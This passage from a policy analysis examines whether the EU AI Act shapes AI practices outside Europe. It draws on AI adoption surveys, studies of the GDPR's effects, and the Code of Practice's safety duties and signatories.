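Microsoft's AI adoption rates for the five largest EU countries average about 37%, weighted by population. The full EU average is probably lower, because 15 of the 27 member states are not among Microsoft's top 25 countries. The ranking had changed little by the second quarter. France reached 49.6% (Rakt, *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA*, 2026), and the United States reached 33.0% and stayed in 21st place (IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

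Bick and colleagues also asked about AI use outside work, which 61% of American respondents reported, compared with 43% to 55% in the European countries. A difference between home and work use therefore doesn't explain why the two sources disagree about France and the US. Some of the disagreement may come from students and people without jobs, whom Microsoft counts and the survey leaves out.

Much of the rest probably comes from how Microsoft makes its estimates. The company starts with anonymised usage data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, its internet access and its population. If the adjustment misses some AI use on Apple devices, for example, the estimates will be too low for countries where those devices are common. Microsoft has also tried to explain the low American ranking. Its *United States AI adoption shows steady growth,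 but distribution remains uneven* reports average use of 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. Low rural use explains only a little of the gap with France, since even the metropolitan rate is about 15 points below the French rate.

Microsoft sells AI assistants and the cloud computing that runs them, so it gains if governments treat a low place in its ranking as a problem to solve. It has a reason to publicise national differences, but no obvious reason to exaggerate French use or understate American use.

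In Eurostat's 2025 household survey, 32.7% of people in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months (*The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union*, 2026). The Italian figure was 19.9%, about ten points below Microsoft's estimate for early 2026. Bick and colleagues think Eurostat's Italian figure is too low, because a separate survey had found the same level of use a year earlier over a period of only one month.

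For AI use at work, the matched worker surveys are the better evidence because similar samples of workers in every country answered the same question. Whether Europeans use AI less overall is much less certain.

### Users, spending and developers' revenue

European companies are adopting AI quickly. According to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, the share of EU firms using it rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, with national shares ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) puts Germany's share at 37% in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, and at 73% for firms with 250 or more employees.

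BingX's *ECB survey*, a summary by a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that about two-thirds of European firms in the European Central Bank's (ECB) 2025 survey used AI, but only about 25% invested in it and many relied on free or open-source tools. The ECB's rate of use is more than three times Eurostat's for the same year, a larger difference than any in these surveys between Europe and the United States.

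The number of users is a poor guide to the EU's regulatory leverage. A firm whose staff use a free chatbot counts as an adopter, but the developer would lose no subscription income from that firm by leaving Europe. Free users still matter somewhat, because some will pay later.

Total spending on AI is a better measure, but it includes chips, consultants and cloud computing as well as models. Three American companies held about 70% of Europe's cloud infrastructure market in 2025, and European companies held about 15%, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*. Much of what Europeans spend on running AI therefore goes to American companies, which gives those companies a reason to stay in Europe. But cloud revenue also comes from ordinary data storage and computing, which have little to do with frontier models.

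The most relevant figure would be the profit that each frontier developer expects to make in the EU, or at least its revenue there. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish the EU's share of its revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports combined sales for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and does not separate AI from advertising.

The worker surveys suggest that, relative to workforce size, the six European countries have about three-quarters as many AI users as the United States, but their workers spend only about 30% to 55% as much working time on AI. Revenue from monthly subscriptions should roughly follow the number of users, while revenue from usage-based pricing should follow the time more closely.

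Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at no less than 15%, which matched its share of world GDP. If EU customers spent three-quarters as much on AI relative to GDP as customers elsewhere, the EU's share would be about 12%, and if they spent half as much, it would be about 8%. These figures probably exaggerate the shortfall, because they are calculated as if the rest of the world used AI as heavily as the United States. Microsoft estimated worldwide use at only 17.8% in early 2026.

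Even if the EU accounted for only 8% of its revenue, a developer with worldwide revenue of EUR 20 billion would earn EUR 1.6 billion a year there. That is several times the compliance costs in the previous section's illustrative example, although a company that spends most of its revenue on computing would lose much less by leaving the EU.

Heavy users may soon matter more to developers' revenue. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more computing than a chatbot that answers single questions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that the use of agents was rising across Europe but still behind other markets (Hale, 2026, *The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic*). If developers increasingly charge by how much computing customers use, the EU's share of their revenue will depend less on how many Europeans use AI and more on how intensively they use it. The surveys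 show Europe furthest behind in intensity of use.

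## What the GDPR shows about rules from a region that does not lead the industry

The closest precedent for the AI Act is the GDPR. The EU wrote it while American companies such as Google and Facebook ran most of the large online platforms, adopted it in April 2016, and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. The GDPR requires companies to limit the personal data they collect, to have a legal basis for using it (such as the person's consent), and to let people see, correct and delete the data held about them. Like the AI Act, it also binds foreign companies that serve people in the EU. Earlier European privacy laws capped fines at between EUR 12,000 and EUR 600,000, depending on the country (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, 2022). The GDPR's maximum is EUR 20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

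Many governments used the GDPR as a model for their own laws. Its effect on what companies did outside Europe was smaller and, in the best-measured case, lasted only a few months.

### Privacy laws outside the EU

The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, lists every country with a data privacy law, starting with Sweden in 1973. The list reached 172 countries by March 2025, growing by an average of 3.3 a year overall and 5.4 a year since 2020. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which keeps a directory of comprehensive privacy laws, has a lower count of 144 countries (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*).

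Neither total is a count of laws that imitate the GDPR. Greenleaf's list includes the EU's 27 members, and his yearly rates imply that more than 80% of the 172 countries had a law before 2020. Some of the older laws followed the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 EU directive.

Changes to existing laws may be a better sign of the GDPR's influence. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* concludes that revisions now matter more than first-time laws. Albania, for example, replaced its 2008 privacy law with one that explicitly aligns with the GDPR, according to the think tank CEPA. Albania wants to join the EU, so it had more reason than most countries to copy EU law. But Brazil, Japan, South Korea and several US states, which have no prospect of membership, have also used the GDPR as a model.

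The GDPR's rules on sending data abroad give other countries a reason to copy it. A company may freely send personal data from the EU to another country if the Commission has issued an *adequacy decision*, a finding that the country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without one, the company usually must use contract terms that the Commission has approved and check that the other country's laws do not undermine them. A country whose companies handle European data, for instance in call centres or payroll services, can make their business easier by passing a law that the Commission will accept.

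Adequacy decisions can explain only part of the spread. By the end of 2025 the Commission had issued them for about 15 countries and territories, while Greenleaf's list has 145 countries outside the EU. Some of the others may have legislated hoping to get a decision, but a government can get one without copying the whole GDPR. Before its decision in 2019, Japan added stricter rules that apply only to data arriving from Europe. The United States has a decision covering companies that join a certification scheme, although it has no general federal privacy law.

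CEPA says governments adopted European-style rules because they wanted to keep data flowing and because many of them shared Europe's concerns about privacy. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, also questions the common view that the EU spread its privacy law through market power alone. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, goes further and argues that the market mechanism Bradford described did not cause foreign legislatures to adopt the GDPR. On his account, governments chose to copy the law without companies first having to apply it worldwide.

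The AI Act does not offer governments a comparable reward for copying it. If New Zealand passed a copy, a developer in Auckland would still face the same EU duties as a developer from a country with no AI law. How well the GDPR's spread predicts the AI Act's therefore depends on why governments copied the GDPR. If they mainly wanted data transfers, the AI Act should spread much less, but it could still spread if they mainly shared Europe's concerns and wanted a ready-made text.

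### Websites before and after May 2018

Studies of American companies' privacy policies disagree about whether the GDPR has had a de facto effect. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, compared companies' US and EU websites and found that 75% of the companies used the same privacy policy on both. They think the cost of complying with two standards explains this, as Bradford's theory would predict. But Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* found that most American online services protect European customers better than American ones. (A "California effect" is an older name for the spread of strict rules, after California's car emission standards.) Both findings could be true, because a single policy can include a section that gives extra rights only to people in the EU.

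Websites' behaviour is better evidence of the GDPR's effect than their privacy policies. Most sites load material from other companies' servers, such as advertisements, videos or visitor-counting scripts, and each request can pass on data about the visitor. Peukert and colleagues tracked these requests on 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. Allowing for the existing trend, they estimated how much the number of outside domains each site contacted fell when the GDPR took effect. They did the same for domains that set *cookies*, small files that let a company recognise the same browser again.

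| Website owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Peukert and colleagues treat the last row as a test of the Brussels effect, because the GDPR did not require those sites to change anything. The effect was small and brief. These sites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a 2.2% drop is about a third of one domain per site, and by November 2018 they were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their cookie use also returned to its earlier level, while sites covered by the law kept using fewer cookies. In October, cookie use fell in all four groups,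 at about the time Safari and Firefox began to block tracking cookies.

The GDPR may not have caused even this small drop. Peukert and colleagues had to rely on the timing of the drop, because there was no group of websites that the law clearly could not affect. They checked one rival explanation, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data in March 2018, and found that requests to Facebook fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal. Some sites in the last row may also have had European visitors that the traffic data missed. And many foreign companies did not know in 2018 whether the GDPR applied to them, so some may have cut tracking for fear of breaking the law, rather than choosing to apply EU rules where they had no duty to.

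The third row may be better evidence of a de facto effect than the last. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg noted in an earlier version of *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that the data came from visits made from the United States. Foreign sites with European audiences had to protect their European visitors, but they also shared less about an American visitor.

Large sites changed less. Peukert and colleagues' estimates imply that among foreign sites with European audiences, those in the world's top 1,000 contacted only about 1% fewer outside domains. Siegmann and Anderljung's point about fixed costs could explain this, since large companies can more easily afford a separate European version. Large sites may also have had less to fix.

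To measure what sites showed to Europeans, Johnson and colleagues visited more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018 while appearing to be in France. One week after the GDPR deadline, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology companies, and three-quarters of the drop happened within two days of the deadline. By the end of the year, the number of these companies was back to its earlier level.

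Johnson and colleagues found that websites responded to the GDPR even when the EU was a minor market for them. Sites with a small share of EU users cut more outside companies than sites with a large share did. They suggest that this is because the GDPR's fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European customers risks a large penalty for a small market. Such a site also gives up little advertising income by tracking its European visitors less. But the visits in the study appeared to come from France, so the result is limited evidence of how those sites treated users outside Europe.

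Europe aimed the GDPR largely at American platforms, but both studies found that it helped the largest of them relative to their smaller rivals, at least for a while. When websites dropped suppliers, they tended to keep Google and Facebook. Johnson and colleagues found that market concentration rose by 17% in the first week, though it too returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. Peukert and colleagues found a rise of only 1.7%. In their data, Google served about 2.6% fewer websites after the GDPR, but its market share grew because its competitors lost more.

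### Slow enforcement

Weak enforcement may be one reason websites went back to using more outside companies. National authorities enforce the GDPR, and the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cross-border cases. For Google, Facebook and many other American companies, that country is Ireland. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 21 of 30 authorities said they lacked the staff, money and technical resources they needed.

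Regulators repeatedly criticised websites' tracking practices but issued no major fines for them until December 2020, when France fined Google EUR 100 million and Amazon EUR 35 million over cookies. France used older EU cookie rules, which let it act without handing the cases to Ireland and Luxembourg. In January 2022 it fined Google another EUR 150 million and Facebook EUR 60 million.

In the meantime, websites decided for themselves what counted as compliance. Most of those that asked for consent offered an "OK" button and put the option to refuse behind a second click. Researchers also found sites that set cookies before the visitor had answered. Johnson and colleagues found the most lasting change in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, where websites were still using 6% fewer companies at the end of 2018. This is only weak evidence that companies respond to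 the risk of punishment, because websites had been adding outside companies for over a decade, and that growth alone may have cancelled out the cuts in other categories.

Fines later became larger and more common. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) cites a tracker that had recorded 1,054 fines worth more than EUR 1.6 billion by April 2022. In May 2023 Ireland fined Facebook's owner, Meta, EUR 1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

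Slow enforcement did not stop other governments from copying the GDPR's text, but it had more effect on how companies behaved. By the time France issued its first cookie fines, consent banners that made the option to refuse hard to find had become normal. If the AI Office is equally slow, developers could likewise settle on their own idea of an adequate safety evaluation.

### Disputed effects on innovation

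Critics of the GDPR say it held back Europe's own technology companies. If so, strict rules could contribute to the slow AI adoption that European governments now worry about. The main studies cover apps, investment and computing.

Janßen and colleagues collected data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. Developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, so some of the missing new apps would have been popular. Using a model of the app market, the economists estimated that the loss would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by 32%. They also surveyed 650 German developers, one in seven of whom said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

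The disappearance of existing apps is the weaker part of this evidence. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at around the same time, and Apple's store saw no similar drop. Europe also produced less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue in 2018, so a European law alone is unlikely to have driven out a third of the world's Android apps. The fall in new apps is stronger evidence because it was about as large in Apple's store. But it began in both stores before the law took effect in May 2018. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law. A maturing market could produce the same pattern, and the study has no comparison group of unaffected apps to distinguish the two explanations.

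Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the EU had 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The relative fall was about 31% for companies that depend heavily on data. The published paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports a much smaller relative fall between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018. This timing supports the view that the GDPR was responsible.

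The comparison assumes that the GDPR left American deals unchanged. If investors moved money from the EU to the US, the gap between the two regions would exceed the EU's actual loss. A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), provides some evidence of this. It found that American investors did fewer deals in the EU after May 2018 and that investors shifted towards companies closer to home. That would still be a loss for European start-ups. The data also end less than a year after the law took effect, and INFORMS notes that the effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six.

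The study of computing, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), has the cleanest design. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare EU companies with similar American companies in the same industries. It leaves out multinationals, which the GDPR might have affected on both sides of the Atlantic. Two years after the GDPR, EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison would predict. From these changes, the paper estimates that the law made data 22% more expensive to use. But data is a small part of most companies' costs, so total production costs rose by only about 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software.

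So a large fall in data use does not mean large economic harm. Part of the fall was also intended, because the GDPR requires companies to keep less personal data. None of the three studies estimates the value of the privacy people gained. But Demirer and colleagues do not count lost innovation, the harm critics worry about most.

Another reply is that some of the cost came from how governments applied the law. Decarolis and Firullo, in a review of the GDPR's economic effects, argue that national authorities interpreted it differently, which left companies uncertain about what it required. INFORMS also says uncertainty about enforcement may have made investors cautious. A law with the same content and a single, clearer regulator might have cost less. The AI Office's central role in supervising general-purpose models should prevent some of this problem, though it does not make the duties clearer.

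Judging by these studies, the GDPR probably reduced data use and early-stage investment in Europe, at least for a time. The evidence that it destroyed a third of the app market is much weaker. The studies also suggest that strict rules and a technology lag could reinforce each other, because investment fell most in the young, data-intensive companies that might have become AI developers.

### The privacy policies of AI developers

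In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of both EU laws in AI companies' documents. They collected 74 privacy policy versions and 115 supplementary documents, up to August 2025, from 11 providers in the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. They then sorted more than 3,000 changes between versions by subject.

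GDPR language was common, including among companies based outside Europe. Several providers changed "personal information" to "personal data", the GDPR's term. Five, including China's DeepSeek, named a "data controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides how to use the data. OpenAI and Anthropic cited individual GDPR articles on data transfers. But only the French company Mistral mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document.

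Tao and colleagues consider the GDPR results consistent with the Brussels effect. But a company can use the GDPR's vocabulary without giving everyone its protections. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and in February 2025 xAI moved the rights of its European users into a separate addendum. The providers also copied from one another. Wording in xAI's and Alibaba's policies closely matches an earlier Anthropic clause about user feedback, so some GDPR terms may have spread through lawyers' templates.

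The near-absence of the AI Act from the privacy policies is weak evidence that it has had little influence. Its duties on general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, the month in which the data end. Companies are also unlikely to use a privacy policy to describe how they test a model for dangerous capabilities or protect its weights. Their published safety frameworks would be a fairer place to look for the Act's influence.

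The study is more informative about what makes companies change their policies. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT. A month later OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis for using data and a notice about model training, and it later added documents on how to opt out of training. The authority eventually fined OpenAI EUR 15 million. In August 2024 Ireland's authority went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train xAI's chatbot Grok, and xAI added a section for Europe about three months later. Tao and colleagues warn that they can show only that the regulators' actions and the policy changes coincided. Still, each change followed action against the company that made it, and few events were followed by changes across the industry. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, had little visible effect on American providers' policies.

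### The GDPR and the AI Act, condition by condition

The table applies Bradford's five conditions to both laws. The last row adds the incentive for governments, which is not part of her theory.

| Condition | GDPR | AI Act's rules on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Europeans used American platforms heavily; Facebook earned about a quarter of its 2018 revenue in Europe | Europeans use AI less at work; the EU may account for roughly 8% to 15% of the world market |
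| Capacity to enforce | Fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover; national authorities, many of them short of resources | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; one main supervisor, with little experience so far |
| Preference for strict rules | Stricter than American federal law; new rights for users and consent rules that cut into advertising income | Stricter than American federal law; some duties resemble what developers already did |
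| Targets that cannot move | Most platforms already had millions of European users | Developers can release each new model in Europe later |
| Products that are hard to split | Websites can treat visitors differently by location | Training, testing and security affect the whole model; product features are easy to split |
| Reward for governments that copy the law | Adequacy decisions | None |

The AI Act has a clear advantage over the GDPR in only one row of the table, the difficulty of offering different versions of a product in different regions. If the GDPR had a limited effect on tracking outside Europe because websites could easily treat European visitors differently, the AI Act's security and testing duties should spread further than the GDPR's limits on tracking did, but its labelling duties should not.

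The size of Europe's AI market limits the AI Act's influence, though probably less than the figures suggest. In 2018 the EU regulated products that its citizens already used every day, so the GDPR is a precedent for regulating technology that a region does not build, but not technology that it is also slow to adopt. The closest evidence on slow adoption comes from websites with few European users, which cut tracking more than other websites did. But they could do so cheaply, whereas a safety evaluation costs a developer the same however many European customers it has.

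The influence of European rules may depend largely on timing. When the GDPR took effect, a platform that left Europe would have lost users and revenue it already had. A developer that delays a new AI model in Europe loses only the extra revenue the model would have earned there in the meantime, and can keep selling its older models. The GDPR itself may have caused some of these delays.

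## Do companies apply EU rules outside Europe? Disclosures and the Code of Practice

Thousands of companies now publish statements about how they govern AI, and some companies outside the EU name the AI Act as their guide. Frontier developers publish more detailed documents, called safety frameworks, that explain how they test and secure their models. These statements and frameworks are the main public evidence on whether the Act has had a de facto effect outside the EU.

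### A count of companies that cite the Act

In July 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, reported that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU. According to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, the Foundation saw a Brussels effect that was "not yet broad-based" but visible where companies have the strongest commercial reasons to align.

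The 47% amounts to about 96 companies, or 3% of the 2,973 the Foundation looked at. In the full sample, about 386 companies (13%) said they followed a formal framework for governing AI. Of these, about 205 (53%) named the AI Act, and the 47% is a share of that group.

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, gives a fuller account of almost the same data and describes the method. A language model read each company's annual reports, policies and web pages and recorded only what they stated explicitly. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their own entries. (One page gives the share of companies with a framework as 28.7%, which does not fit the sector figures beside it.) The Foundation chose mostly large companies, with 1,279 in Asia, 676 in Europe outside Britain, and 600 in North America. At most 676 of them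 are in the EU, so at least 16% of the EU companies cited the Act, compared with at most about 4% of the others.

Companies that named a framework cited the AI Act far more often than its main rivals. Only 12% of them named the American NIST framework, and 10% named standards from the International Organization for Standardization.

But the Act legally binds many foreign companies, so their compliance is not a de facto effect. Hajdari first states that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, then explains that foreign firms face the same binding obligations. Greenleaf separates the Act's legal reach from voluntary adoption by companies, but the Foundation counts the two together.

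Many of the 96 companies probably have legal duties. About 34 are American, and more than half of those are IT companies. Hajdari attributes the North American total largely to technology and healthcare firms with a significant EU business. About 23 more are European companies based outside the EU, mainly in Britain, Switzerland and Norway. To find a de facto effect, researchers would have to check whether these companies also follow the Act for products they sell only outside the EU.

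A company can also cite the Act without following it. Across the whole sample, 12.4% of companies reported a policy requiring human oversight of AI systems, and 2.7% reported keeping a register of their AI models. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than a quarter check whether their AI could harm employees' rights, according to Hajdari. The Act's rules on stand-alone high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so companies that cited those rules were at most preparing for them. Foreign companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on having an AI plan, board oversight and openness about data, but this may only be because foreign companies that cite an EU law are unusually large and well organised.

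The count also has little relevance to safety norms as defined here, because many companies in the sample use AI without building advanced models. The sample includes 338 materials companies and 328 utilities, and any promise they make to follow the Act does not affect how a developer such as OpenAI tests its models.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The EU's most detailed instructions for frontier developers are in the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its three chapters. Any provider of a general-purpose model can use the transparency and copyright chapters to show that it complies with the AI Act. The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies with systemic-risk models.

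The Commission had independent experts write the Code of Practice. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* sets out three measures on documenting a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has nine authors. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2022 forecast of the Act's Brussels effect.

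AI companies did not write the Code of Practice, but they had several chances to influence the experts who did. After the third draft, the experts took comments through a survey, working groups and workshops for model providers, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry, according to a Reuters report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*.

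### What the safety and security chapter requires

A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety and security framework, which explains when it will test its models, how it will judge the results and who is responsible. For each main risk, the framework defines tiers based on what a model can do, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next one. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

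The company then looks for risks in the model itself. It must always consider the Commission's four large-scale risks, which range from weapons to harmful manipulation, and search for others. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testing continues after release. The company must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, generally including the version with the fewest safeguards.

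The company may then continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office.

The minimum for security is more concrete. The company must plan to protect its model against insiders and against a group comparable to ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to EUR 1 million. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one.

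By the time the model goes on sale, the AI Office should have a *model report*. This contains the test results, a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Companies generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They must also report serious incidents, with deadlines that start when they learn that their model was involved:

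| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Samwald and colleagues did not ask companies to do any of this for models they sell only outside the EU. But the assessment covers a model's whole life, including development, so if a company plans to sell a model in the EU, the Code affects decisions its California laboratory makes long before the European launch.

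### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. An earlier version of the list had 28. Eight lesser-known names no longer appear and one has been added, but these large developers are on both versions. Neither version includes DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of China's leading developers.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Signing the whole Code does not guarantee compliance either, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

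### Safety frameworks before and after July 2025

If the Code changed what developers do, their safety frameworks should show some sign of it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the Code with developers' frameworks in late 2025. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers how companies make decisions, *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) covers the risks they consider, and *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) covers their safeguards. The comparison lists a dated framework for each of five American developers but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

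| Developer | Signed the Code? | Framework compared in late 2025 | Date of that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| Meta | No | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | 14 July 2025 |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 |
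| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but months later each still had a framework written before the final text came out. Drafts of the Code were already public in the spring of 2025 and could have influenced these frameworks, but the frameworks' basic design is older. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates its first version to 19 September 2023, about three months before the EU agreed on the AI Act. That version required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft once a model reached a certain level of capability, much as the Code's risk tiers do.

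Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 is better evidence of the Code's influence, because it added harmful manipulation to the dangers the company tracks. Anthropic seems to have made a similar change later. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's new AI law and "other regulatory requirements". The announcement listed cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. In July 2026, days before the Commission gained its power to fine model developers, an updated Anthropic page on the framework also listed harmful manipulation.

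The EU's Code is a likely reason Anthropic added manipulation, since the company had apparently considered the framework sufficient for California without that addition. But Anthropic gives no reason, and the December announcement may have left manipulation out even though the framework covered it. The framework applies to the company's frontier models and states no limit to those sold in Europe. If the Code did cause the change, this would be a de facto effect, though a small one, because adding a risk to a list shows little about how thoroughly a company tests for it.

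Anthropic also keeps this framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as its own view of best practice. In July 2026 the policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research, but not manipulation. Anthropic may therefore assess manipulation worldwide because regulators expect it, without treating it as one of the main catastrophic risks.

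The Code had little influence on the policy's revision in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) narrowed what it promised to do alone and made its more ambitious safety plans public goals instead of firm commitments. It said that test results had been too ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could put some of the planned safeguards in place alone. It also began publishing risk reports every three to six months. These resemble the Code's regular model reports, but Anthropic traces the idea to a report it wrote in May 2025, before the Code was final.

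Comparing model reports would reveal more, but outsiders cannot do it. Anthropic was already publishing *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, before the Code existed, whereas the full report required by the Code goes to the AI Office. A company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and it may leave out commercially sensitive information. Much of the best evidence on whether the Code improved testing is therefore confidential.

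### What the Code took from the companies

Much of the safety and security chapter has precedents in developers' existing practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the third draft with commitments and practices that leading companies had adopted voluntarily. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it said that the required frameworks "build upon" its own policy. In 2026 it cited the Code and laws in California and New York as examples of governments starting to require what companies had first done voluntarily.

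Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as the source of these ideas, but the dates support its account. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. The ideas of risk tiers and testing before release seem to have passed mainly from the companies to the EU.

The Code's clearest additions are duties to a regulator, the AI Office. Developers now have to show it an unredacted framework, justify each release and report incidents within days. A company can easily limit these duties to the EU. Testing and security are harder to limit in this way, but leading developers had already done some of this work. Anthropic, for example, introduced stronger safeguards against misuse and theft in May 2025. The Code therefore changed leading companies least in the areas where its requirements are most likely to apply worldwide.

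Rules that copy companies' existing practices can still matter later. A company can weaken a voluntary policy at will, as Anthropic's 2026 revision shows, but it cannot freely drop a practice that the law requires. Anthropic made this argument for California's law, which it said would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. The Code could have the same effect on any model that a developer sells in the EU, and customers elsewhere would benefit from the same testing and security. A before-and-after comparison would not show this influence, because the company's conduct would stay the same.

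The Code may also influence developers that have not yet written a framework. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a sample framework based mainly on the Code and, to a lesser extent, on existing company policies. A new developer that adopted it would follow procedures from the EU wherever it sold its models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code's safety and security chapter could indicate what the world will come to expect of frontier developers. Neither METR nor CSET offers evidence that a developer has changed its conduct.

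Developers have responded less fully when the EU asked for something new, such as the public summary of training content. Before enforcement began, leading commercial developers had described their data only broadly, while the open-source company Hugging Face had published detailed descriptions, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. The Commission could not yet fine them, so companies may just have been waiting until they had to comply. Still, this is a reason not to treat signing the Code as proof of compliance, even within the EU.

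### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (quoted in Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also endorsed complaints from European businesses that such rules would hold back frontier models and the companies that build on them.

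The charge that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis. The Act exempts a model's development before it reaches the market, but the Code commits signatories to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. Objections to the copyright chapter alone cannot explain why Meta did not sign. The Commission had already clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), so Meta could have signed only the safety and security chapter, as xAI did.

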